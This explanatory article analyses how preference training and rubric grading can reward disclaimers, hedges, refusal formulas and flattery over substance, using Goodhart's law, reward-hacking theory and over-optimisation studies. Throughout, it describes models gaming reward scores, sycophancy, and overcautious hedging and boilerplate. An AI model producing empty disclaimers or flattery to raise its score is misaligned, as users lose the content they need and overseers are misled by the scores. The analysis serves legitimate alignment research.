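# Surface markers of responsibility in trained language models, and how optimisation comes to reward disclaimers, hedges and stock phrases

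## Surface markers and how training scores text

Assistants built on language models often mention that they are not doctors, apologise, say that a question has no simple answer, or suggest talking to a professional. Such phrases, along with certain tones and formats, are surface markers, which signal a quality such as care or honesty but can appear in a text that lacks it. Developers train assistants to write text that scores well with human raters and automatic graders. Scores can rise even if the answers only sound better, and researchers have been trying to find out how often this happens, with which markers, and how much it harms users.

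Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to combine two medicines that are dangerous together. One possible answer, the plain warning, names the interaction and tells the user not to take the two together. A second, the warning with a disclaimer, says exactly the same thing and adds that this is general information and that the user should check with a pharmacist. A third, the bare disclaimer, recommends the pharmacist and adds some pleasant remarks about being careful with medicines, but leaves out the interaction.

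Here the disclaimer is the marker, and the outcome it should help bring about is that the user doesn't take the dangerous combination. Someone who skims the answers for signs of responsibility will find as many in the bare disclaimer as in the warning with a disclaimer. They will find none in the plain warning, even though it contains the one fact the user needs.

The disclaimer is accurate, since the assistant does not know the user's doses or other prescriptions and a pharmacist can ask. Some users who get only the bare disclaimer will ring the pharmacy and come to no harm, so the disclaimer is not just padding. Whether it adds anything to the warning depends on what users do, which nobody can determine from the wording. The plain warning and the warning with a disclaimer have the same medical content and differ only in the disclaimer, which makes them a counterfactual pair. If a grader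 scores them differently, the disclaimer is the reason. Comparing the plain warning with the bare disclaimer is a stricter test, of whether the marker can outweigh the content.

### From written examples to rewards

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in text from the internet, which is a different task from answering questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Developers have since changed much of the method, but its stages are still recognisable.

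The first stage is imitation. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to make such answers more probable. The model learned to respond to a prompt the way the contractors did, and nobody graded its own writing at this stage.

Next come comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single number. The training ties the gap between two numbers to the odds that a rater will choose one response over the other:

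P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the score. If one response scores two points higher than the other, the formula predicts that a rater will choose it about 88 percent of the time. If raters prefer a warning with a disclaimer to the plain warning in 60 percent of cases, a reward model that fits their choices well will score the version with the disclaimer about 0.4 points higher. The formula has no term for pharmacology or for what the user does next.

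The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training now goes by the name of policy, since the mathematics treats it as a probability distribution over responses. It writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards whatever scored well. For each response the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the policy, π₀ is the model from the imitation stage, and β sets the price of drifting away from it. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a rising score still brings a better outcome. (Their final models also mixed in some ordinary next-word prediction, to protect other skills.)

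This training loop doesn't measure what happens to the user. The OpenAI team at first had labelers judge whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower criteria that a labeler can judge from the text alone, such as whether a response is inappropriate for a customer assistant. They called these criteria proxies, an accurate term for measurable scores that stand in for an outcome. It's hard to see what else they could have done, but under such criteria a response can score well by sounding responsible even if it isn't useful.

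A more recent variant replaces or supplements the reward model with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that another language model (an LLM judge) checks one at a time. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends weighting factual correctness above stylistic clarity and including negative criteria for common errors. OpenAI's medical test HealthBench uses a similar method for evaluation. Its criteria carry positive or negative points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025), and its grading prompt, reproduced in *MEDIC* (2024), requires a true-or-false verdict on each.

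Scores depend heavily on how a rubric weights its criteria. *WHBench* (2026), a test of models on women's health, gives six points for passing a safety criterion, deducts five for failing it, and deducts only one for poor formatting, so a tidy but dangerous answer cannot score well. Suppose a rubric uses the same six and minus five for naming the drug interaction, and adds an invented two points for recommending a pharmacist. The plain warning then scores 6, the warning with a disclaimer 8, and the disclaimer alone −3. The rubric ranks the last two correctly, but the disclaimer adds two points to both, so a policy that cannot identify the interaction can still move from −5 to −3 by including it. A rubric that adds up separate points rewards the marker regardless of what accompanies it.

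### Goodhart's law

Economists met this problem earlier with the money supply. In the early 1970s central banks began to target whichever measure of it had tracked incomes and inflation most reliably. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England according to Central Banking, wrote in a paper for a conference in Sydney that July that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it for control purposes. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, lists the paper as the first reference to what people now call Goodhart's law.

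Goodhart seems not to have meant much by the remark. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he calls it "a throwaway line in a speech". A first-person account titled *Goodhart’s law* (2018), which a central banking blog reposted without a source, describes it similarly and adds that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The general version came from other fields. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's. Her paper *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) dealt with audits of British universities, and her case is closer to the medicine question than Goodhart's is. She observed that the auditors looked less at the students' education than at the institution's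 provision for it. Later writers have split the law into several formal types, according to why the measure and the goal diverge.

In language-model training, the reward is the measure. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Nathan Lambert explains that the proxy score usually climbs throughout training, while the true objective improves for a while and then declines. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning the reward even on new prompts, so the run will look healthy to a developer who checks only the reward on held-out prompts. Central banks faced people who changed their behaviour in response to a target, but a policy can exploit the reward without any motive to cheat, because the training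 algorithm repeats what scored well.

Lambert lists stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", hedging and over-apologising among the signs of over-optimisation in early chat models. He is recalling his experience as a practitioner and gives no counts. In the same lecture he also defends style. Preference training often keeps the facts of an answer but rearranges them under headings and in lists, which he thinks helps readers. If he is right, a marker that becomes more common in training may be an improvement.

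### Four routes into a model

Goodhart's law makes it tempting to explain every disclaimer as the product of a gamed score, but some disclaimers have duller histories.

A policy may have copied the marker from the example answers it was trained to imitate. If the contractors who wrote those answers ended each medical one with advice to see a doctor, the policy will do the same after the imitation stage, before any scorer exists.

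Written labeling instructions can also ask for a marker directly. OpenAI's instructions told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is part of the reason InstructGPT hedged so much. They think labelers following the instructions tended to favour outputs that hedge, and the reward model learned this preference. In their example, the model was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and the researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. The model's response began with a claim that the result couldn't be predicted accurately, listed the factors involved, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break.

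Medical rubrics include such requests explicitly. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI-written search summaries on health questions against HealthBench criteria. It then repeated the analysis without the criteria about seeking or referring to care, which it identified by phrases like "see a doctor" and "call 911". Removing these criteria left 247 summaries with no accuracy or completeness criteria. A model trained on such a rubric would learn to write referrals because they raise its score, even though a physician may have good reasons to want them in an answer.

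Written instructions can also tell a judge not to reward surface markers by themselves. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), these instructions cover length, headings, confident wording and polish. A judge may not follow such instructions reliably, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a rubric's wording and format can themselves change the scores.

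Raters may also reward a marker simply because they like it, without being told to. A rater who can't check a claim about a drug interaction has to judge by the text, and a careful tone is reassuring. OpenAI generally told its labelers to skip items beyond their expertise, which helps only if they know where their expertise ends. Lambert says that ordinary users keep preferring longer answers because these seem more thorough and trustworthy. He is discussing length, but the same mechanism could well apply to disclaimers. In *WHBench*, clinicians' reference answers averaged 94 words, against 200 to 500 for a typical model, which gives reason to doubt that a thorough answer needs to be that long. When raters do like a marker, a reward model that scores it highly is reflecting their preferences correctly, but what raters prefer may not be what benefits users.

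Finally, the scorer may have learned the marker as a shortcut. Suppose raters who know pharmacology judge answers only on whether they name the interaction between two drugs. If the answers that name it also tend to carry disclaimers, the reward model can predict the ratings fairly well from the disclaimer, which is much easier to detect than a correct statement about the drugs. It will then score too highly an answer that has the disclaimer but doesn't name the interaction, which the same raters would have rejected. LLM judges make mistakes of their own, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records cases in which the judge credited a claim that the response had only implied.

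The shortcut is the clearest failure of optimisation of the four, because the scorer is wrong and training exploits the error. Liking can also become a failure of optimisation if training pushes a marker far past the amount that helped anyone. Copied and requested markers mostly come from people's decisions, good or bad, which training carried out faithfully. Refusal formulas, the set phrases assistants use to decline requests, can arise in any of these four ways.

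The difference matters for repair, since better example answers will not correct a mistaken reward model, and a better reward model will still reward what its instructions request. The finished text doesn't reveal the cause, because a phrase like "Please consult a pharmacist" looks the same in every case. To find out, a researcher has to read the examples and the instructions, and then give the same counterfactual pairs to the raters and to the reward model. If informed raters are indifferent to the disclaimer but the reward model scores answers higher for including it, that suggests the reward model has learned a shortcut.

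These routes can also combine. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes a method that replaces most human feedback with the judgments of an AI system working from a short list of written principles. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that over-trained models in the original experiments could become too harsh, or could answer most hostile test prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers called this Goodharting. They also rewrote the principles to discourage over-reactive and accusatory answers, and behaviour seemed to improve, though they judged this only informally. So the wording of the principles, as well as the amount of training, apparently affected the harshness. It is less clear whether the rewrite reduced the boilerplate.

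### What would count as evidence

The claim that optimisation has produced an empty marker has three parts, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The marker raises the score when the content stays fixed.
2. Training on that score makes the marker more frequent.
3. The outcome does not improve in step.

Counterfactual pairs can establish the first part, but they can't show whether a policy will ever learn to exploit the extra score, which may be too small to matter beside everything else the scorer rewards. The second part requires counting the marker before and after training, and preferably in another training run whose scorer doesn't reward the marker, to check whether the increase has some other cause. The third requires measuring, independently of the scorer, whether users avoided the dangerous combination or, failing that, whether the answers named it. "In step" allows for partial success.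 If disclaimers spread from one answer in ten to nine in ten and a handful of users are safer for it, the disclaimers have done some good but have still increased far more than safety has.

By this test, the pumpkin example is only suggestive. On the first part, Ouyang and colleagues suspect a problem with their reward model but don't test for it on matched pairs. On the second, they offer a prompt picked to illustrate the problem and give no count of hedges before and after training. On the third, their broader results favour the training. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3. The same model could be more truthful than its predecessor and less likely to say what happens to a pumpkin. An overall improvement therefore can't show that the model's hedges are useful, and the third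 part of the test has to measure the outcome that the particular marker was meant to serve.

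## Why optimisation favours cheap markers in theory

A disclaimer is easy for a language model to write because it requires no pharmacology and suits almost any medical question. To name a dangerous drug interaction, the model must have learned about it. Lambert says his intuition is that reinforcement learning will always optimise the easiest objective to move, and the mathematics of preference training partly supports this. The reward model represents a preference among raters as a number, and training on that number makes the preferred behaviour a habit. Some training methods do this even when the number is tiny. The three calculations that show this are illustrative and use invented inputs, not measurements of any model.

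### Learning the shortcut

Reward models use the Bradley-Terry model to represent a rater's choice between two answers. Under this model, the gap between the answers' scores is r₁ − r₂ = ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that the rater prefers the first answer.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers about medicines. Only one answer in each pair has a disclaimer, and raters choose the one with the disclaimer in 80 pairs. Suppose also that the scorer can detect the disclaimer but can't detect whether an answer names the right drug interaction. It can then learn only a weight for the disclaimer, and the weight that best fits the ratings is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

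The disclaimer would get the same weight if the raters were pharmacists who ignored disclaimers and chose whichever answer named the drug interaction, provided that was the answer with the disclaimer in 80 pairs and the one without it in the other 20. A scorer that could recognise the interaction would give the disclaimer no weight, because the interaction alone would predict all 100 choices. The disclaimer's weight therefore depends on what the scorer can detect as well as on what raters like.

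Real scorers fall somewhere in between. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, describe reward models that rely on verbosity and an agreeable tone because these correlate with the raters' choices. Model size seems to matter too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that when policies were trained on preferences without a separate reward model, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. A disclaimer is about as simple a feature as length, but the study didn't test disclaimers.

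### Amplifying it

The penalty for drifting from the original model is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the log of how much more probable each response has become. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a known formula for the policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

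(Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) Training multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a disclaimer earns a reward bonus and responses with and without it are otherwise equal, training multiplies the odds of a disclaimer by e^(bonus/β).

Let the original model add a disclaimer to 20 percent of its responses, so the odds are 0.25. With a bonus of 0.5 and β at 0.1, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148, and the odds rise to 37. About 97 percent of responses now carry the disclaimer. With β at 0.5 the multiplier is only 2.7, and the share is about 40 percent. The weight of 1.39 from the first calculation has a stronger effect:

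| Penalty β | Share with a bonus of 0.5 | Share with a bonus of 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 97% | over 99.9% |

In this example, raters chose the marked answer 80 percent of the time, but with a weak penalty the policy marks nearly every response. The optimum doesn't reproduce the raters' proportions, because the only benefit of writing the less popular version is a smaller penalty.

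The formula also favours what the model already does. Suppose naming the interaction earns the same bonus of 0.5, but the original model does so in only 1 percent of its responses. At β = 0.1 that share rises to 60 percent, compared with 97 percent for the disclaimer. If the original model never names the interaction, the share stays at zero, because zero multiplied by 148 is still zero. Shapira and colleagues' exact expression for the change in a yes-or-no feature includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the original share, so the share barely changes if the feature is almost never or almost always present. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a disclaimer more frequent when the policy has already copied it at the imitation stage.

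Real responses also differ in ways other than the marker, so whether training makes the marker more or less common can depend on how strong the training is. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the effect of light training depends on the average rewards of marked and unmarked responses, but the effect of strong training depends increasingly on rare responses with very high rewards. Suppose every unmarked response scores 1, while nine in ten marked responses score 0 and the tenth scores 3, so marked responses score lower on average. Light training (β = 5) reduces their share from 20 to 18 percent, but strong training (β = 0.5) raises it from 20 to 58 percent. A developer who tested only light training would conclude that training discourages the marker.

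### Ties

With β at 0.1, the formula predicts that a bonus of 0.005 raises the share of disclaimers only from 20 percent to 20.8 percent. But some methods rescale rewards before using them, which can make the effect of such a small bonus larger.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common method of this kind. The policy generates several responses to one prompt, and each response receives an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the advantage as a standardised reward, calculated by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

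If two of eight equally good responses carry a disclaimer that earns a bonus b, the average reward is b/4 above the score without the bonus, and each marked response is 0.75b above the average. The formula for yes-or-no rewards in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a standard deviation of b·√(¼ · ¾), or about 0.433b. Dividing each response's distance from the average by this figure gives an advantage of about +1.73 for the marked responses and −0.58 for the rest. The bonus cancels out, so the advantages are the same whether b is 0.5 or 0.005.

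Two details of the software qualify this slightly. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses a version of the standard deviation that divides by one less than the group size, which would lower the 1.73 to 1.62. The denominator also includes a small constant, so the effect of a bonus does fade once the bonus is close to that constant in size. The same paper notes that a group with identical rewards provides no useful training signal, so without the disclaimer these eight responses would have had no effect on training.

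The marker has much less influence when the answers differ in substance. If four of the eight answers earn 6 points for naming the interaction, and each half includes one of the two disclaimers (still worth 0.5), a disclaimer adds only about 0.17 to a response's advantage, compared with 2.31 in the tied group. Ties should become more common as a policy learns the substance, and they are also common on questions it can't answer at all, so markers may have the most influence on the questions it handles best and worst.

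Chance adds to the effect, because training can only reward responses that the policy generates. If 20 percent of responses carry a disclaimer and 1 percent name the interaction, 83 percent of groups of eight will contain at least one disclaimer, but only 8 percent will contain a response that names the interaction.

How much damage this does in practice is less certain. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a 2026 study of recommendation systems, derives the same advantage for a suggestion named by one of 40 people as for one named by all 40. It calls this a worst case, and dividing by the group's standard deviation helped one of its small models. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found the opposite with a learned reward model. Leaving out the division raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 percent on a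 chat test and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on a creative writing test. It made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. The paper's explanation is that division magnifies noise when rewards are close together and unreliable, which describes a disclaimer bonus fairly well. But another language model judged the chat and creative writing tests, and the study did not count disclaimers.

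### Four ways for a measure to fail

In each calculation, the score departs from what users need, but the causes differ. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four causes in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

In the *regressional* variety, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. A rater's passing preference for disclaimers is one example of such noise. The highest-scoring answers will tend to get part of their score from it, but they will still tend to be better than average. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality 1.6 points above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variety to beat, because one can simply discount the score.

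*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes past the range in which anyone observed the relationship. The training comparisons may contain only answers with no disclaimer and answers with one, and those with one may be better. A reward model could then score answers with more disclaimers higher still, and the policy might write five of them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes: the model may be too simple to capture the relationship, or the relationship itself may change at the extremes. The second would occur if users read an occasional warning but skipped warnings once every answer had one.

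The *causal* variety occurs when optimisation raises a measure that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Careful writers check their facts and also tend to add disclaimers, so answers with disclaimers are more accurate, but adding a disclaimer to a careless answer doesn't make it more accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. The pharmacists' ratings above are an example if a policy learns to produce the disclaimer without the care that usually accompanies it.

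*Adversarial* failure requires another agent with its own goals. A company that knows a safety test counts disclaimers could instruct its assistant to add them just to score better. Manheim and Garrabrant also include incentives that backfire, as in the possibly apocryphal story that a bounty on cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. A data supplier paid according to how cautious its example answers look might add disclaimers to all of them. An ordinary policy that drifts towards disclaimers doesn't belong in this category.

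### When a proxy can go wrong

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. If the pair is unhackable, improving the proxy score can never make the true result worse, so the proxy is safe to optimise.

They prove that unhackability is a very demanding standard. If policies can assign any probabilities to responses, the only unhackable pairs are those in which both rewards rank all policies identically or one reward is constant. For a finite set of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor identical to the true reward in its ranking.

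The invented drug-interaction rubric gives 6 points for naming the interaction, minus 5 for leaving it out, and plus 2 for recommending a pharmacist. If only the interaction matters to the user, this rubric can favour the worse of two policies on average, even though any single answer that names the interaction outscores any that doesn't. A policy that names the interaction 90 percent of the time and never adds the disclaimer averages 4.9 points. A policy that names it only 80 percent of the time but always adds the disclaimer averages 5.8, while leaving twice as many users without the warning. Under this rubric, a disclaimer on every answer can make up for about 18 percentage points of missing warnings.

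Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from a guarantee of hacking, so training may never move from the first policy to the second. They also consider their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts even cases where a policy with a low proxy score would have been excellent, and training is unlikely to find such a policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers an alternative that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the original policy, and hacking occurs only if the optimised policy ends up worse than the original. A model that went from naming 70 percent of interactions to naming 80 percent, while adding disclaimers everywhere, would not count as hacking under this definition. Users would be better off than before, though less so than they could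 have been. The choice of definition matters a good deal for surface markers, because much of the complaint about empty disclaimers concerns lost improvement rather than outright harm.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

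They used two methods. Best-of-n does no further training, and simply generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The a term describes the early gains, and the b term the eventual loss. In an invented best-of-n example with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. The whole gain is gone by d = 4. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. This is better support than a curve fitted after the fact usually has.

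Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their gold scores held up longer. Larger policies did not over-optimise noticeably more. The KL penalty acted much like stopping the training early and didn't give a better gold score for the same amount of drift, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They attribute the eventual decline in gold score mainly to extremal failure, and their example is a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers are better. They had observed policies that wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better.

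The experiment would miss any bias towards disclaimers in the gold model itself, which had learned from human ratings. If the gold model had learned to reward disclaimers, a policy that added more of them would seem to be improving. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't capture the mismatch between ratings and what people want. The curves measure how far a copy departs from the gold model, so they may understate the problem wherever the gold model is wrong too.

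*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, and that correcting for length didn't cure over-optimisation and might have worsened it. Removing one marker from the score apparently leaves others to exploit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. When the number of comparisons is the limit, going from a thousand to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent. If the gold model favours disclaimers, the extra comparisons would also train the proxy to favour them.

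### Heavy and light tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true usefulness plus an error, and shows that whether optimisation ends badly depends largely on how often extreme errors occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are rare but not exponentially rare. If errors follow such a distribution, a policy can produce a response with an error of 1,000 once in a thousand times, which raises its average reward by about 1 and barely changes its behaviour otherwise. The paper proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while being no more useful than it.

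If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty enough can make the optimal policy arbitrarily useful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) draws a similar distinction with a simpler model. Normally distributed errors weaken the link between measure and goal only slightly, but sufficiently heavy-tailed errors can make the two negatively correlated among the top scores.

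Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for word sequences with unusually high rewards, but those they found were so improbable that using them 1 percent of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 for a reward gain of less than 0.03. The error from a fixed disclaimer bonus is also light-tailed, because it can't exceed the bonus. It could grow without limit only if the scorer added the bonus again for every repetition.

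That is reassuring only if the errors are independent of usefulness, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors usually aren't. This is how they reconcile their theorem with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. In one of their counterexamples, errors average zero at every level of usefulness but are large only for middling responses. Hard optimisation then selects middling responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, and the gain in usefulness disappears. Disclaimers could plausibly work this way if a scorer judges excellent and terrible answers accurately but readily overrates cautious answers with little substance.

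### What the formulas leave out

The amplification formula depends on the size of a reward but not on the reason for it. If the disclaimer makes some users ring a pharmacist, it deserves part of its bonus, and the rise from 20 to 97 percent may be a success. Lambert gives a similar example about length. Starling Beta, an open model, rose ten places on a public leaderboard where people vote between answers, and he thinks its longer answers helped those people. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that keeps agreement with a user's false beliefs from increasing while changing the trained policy as little as possible. A similar penalty on disclaimers would remove useful and useless ones alike, unless the scorer could tell them apart.

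None of these results predicts whether a habit will spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. Shapira and colleagues solve for the best policy separately for each prompt. If the scorer rewards disclaimers only on medical questions, the share of tax answers with disclaimers does not change under their formula. A real language model uses the same parameters for both, so an update on one can change the other, and OpenAI has seen a rewarded habit spread in this way. Gao and colleagues average the score over many kinds of prompt, which would hide such a spread, and the theorems of Skalse and Kwa compare policies without describing how training gets from one to another. To find out whether disclaimers spread, a developer would have to reward them on medical questions only and then count how often they appear in tax advice.

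## Which phrases and tones raters and reward models prefer

The calculations so far assumed that the disclaimer earns a bonus. Researchers have used two designs to test whether real raters and reward models give such bonuses. One runs regressions on existing preference data to see which features are associated with preferred answers or high scores. The other compares counterfactual pairs, such as the warning with and without a disclaimer.

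A regression on medicine questions would start with thousands of answers, each labelled for features such as length, correctness and the presence of a disclaimer. The coefficient for disclaimers estimates how much higher an answer scores with a disclaimer than without one when all other labels match. This design uses answers as models wrote them, with markers in their natural proportions, but it can adjust only for labelled features. If careful answers tend to carry disclaimers and nobody labelled care, the coefficient for disclaimers will include any preference for care.

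Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem if the rewrite changes only the phrase or tone being tested. They don't explain how a reward model came to value disclaimers or establish whether it is wrong to do so, though showing the same pairs to people helps with the second question.

### What goes with a high score

Much of the early work concerned flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) summarises this and many later audits, including one by Findeis and colleagues (2025). They found that simply preferring the longer answer matched 57.1 percent of the votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models. That is a gap of only about 0.29 points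 under the Bradley-Terry formula, though training with a weak penalty could amplify it.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) applied regression to the reward scores themselves. They used 160,800 pairs of conversations that Anthropic published for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every conversation for 19 features. The data were meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, but a reward model might also learn the others, including eloquence, positive sentiment and refusal, by accident. The researchers then compared two small open reward models from the same developer, only one of which had been trained on these conversations.

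The model without this preference training scored harmless responses 0.85 points lower than harmful ones with otherwise identical labels. The model with it scored them 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. It added only 0.81 points for eloquence, compared with 1.40 for the model without the training, so preference training doesn't raise the score for every surface feature.

The trained model also rewarded refusals more. The regression already adjusts for harmlessness, so refusing seems to raise the score in itself, perhaps because the reward model has partly learned to recognise the form of a refusal. But the harmlessness label is only yes or no, so refusals may instead score higher because they are the most clearly harmless of the harmless responses.

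In 26 percent of the pairs it was trained on, this reward model preferred the response that people had rejected. Some of these disagreements probably come from the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo detected no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73 percent of pairs. Among the pairs that both reward models got "wrong" and where GPT-4 Turbo did detect a difference, its choice matched the human one only 34 percent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo isn't a neutral judge, though, because language models may make the same mistakes about what helpful text looks like.

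The labels for tone are the weakest part of this design. Revel and colleagues had two other language models label a 1 percent sample. Their harmlessness labels largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's, but some of their sentiment and eloquence labels had no correlation with GPT-4 Turbo's. The coefficient for harmlessness is therefore more reliable than those for a positive or eloquent tone.

### The same answer with one feature changed

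Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword about 1,600 pairs, telling it to change only vocabulary and grammar. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74 to 71 percent. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred response became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by about 13 percent. This effect is small and depends on the unstable sentiment labels.

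In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) designed their pairs more carefully. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the exaggeration, producing the base version. Because both versions came from the rewriter, scorers were less likely to be reacting to its style. Three people and four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters judged each pair.

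On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs, but the rate varied a lot by feature. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time. People liked lists about as much, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15 percent of these pairs. A policy that learns to write lists from such a reward model is therefore learning something raters like.

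For jargon and vagueness, however, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. One vague answer included "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". Nothing in it is false, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to falsify. The bare disclaimer about medicines is also hard to falsify, but the experiment didn't test disclaimers, and a disclaimer can be specific about what the assistant doesn't know.

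In the sycophancy result, reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6 percent of individual pairs. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, so a scorer that ignored the text would disagree with them on 50 percent of pairs. The reward models were therefore only modestly better than chance at predicting when people would prefer flattery.

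Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a possible source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the data that had trained all four reward models. When only one answer had a list, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 percent, equivalent to a Bradley-Terry gap of about 0.18. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model. This looks like the shortcut from the earlier calculation, but that is an inference, because the imbalance for jargon is slight and people judged features differently when a rewrite made them conspicuous.

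The rewrites also changed more than they should have. In the published example for length, the short answer says that exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one is wordy, but it also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentions resistance training. A reader could prefer it for that advice, so the apparent preference for padding may partly be a preference for more information.

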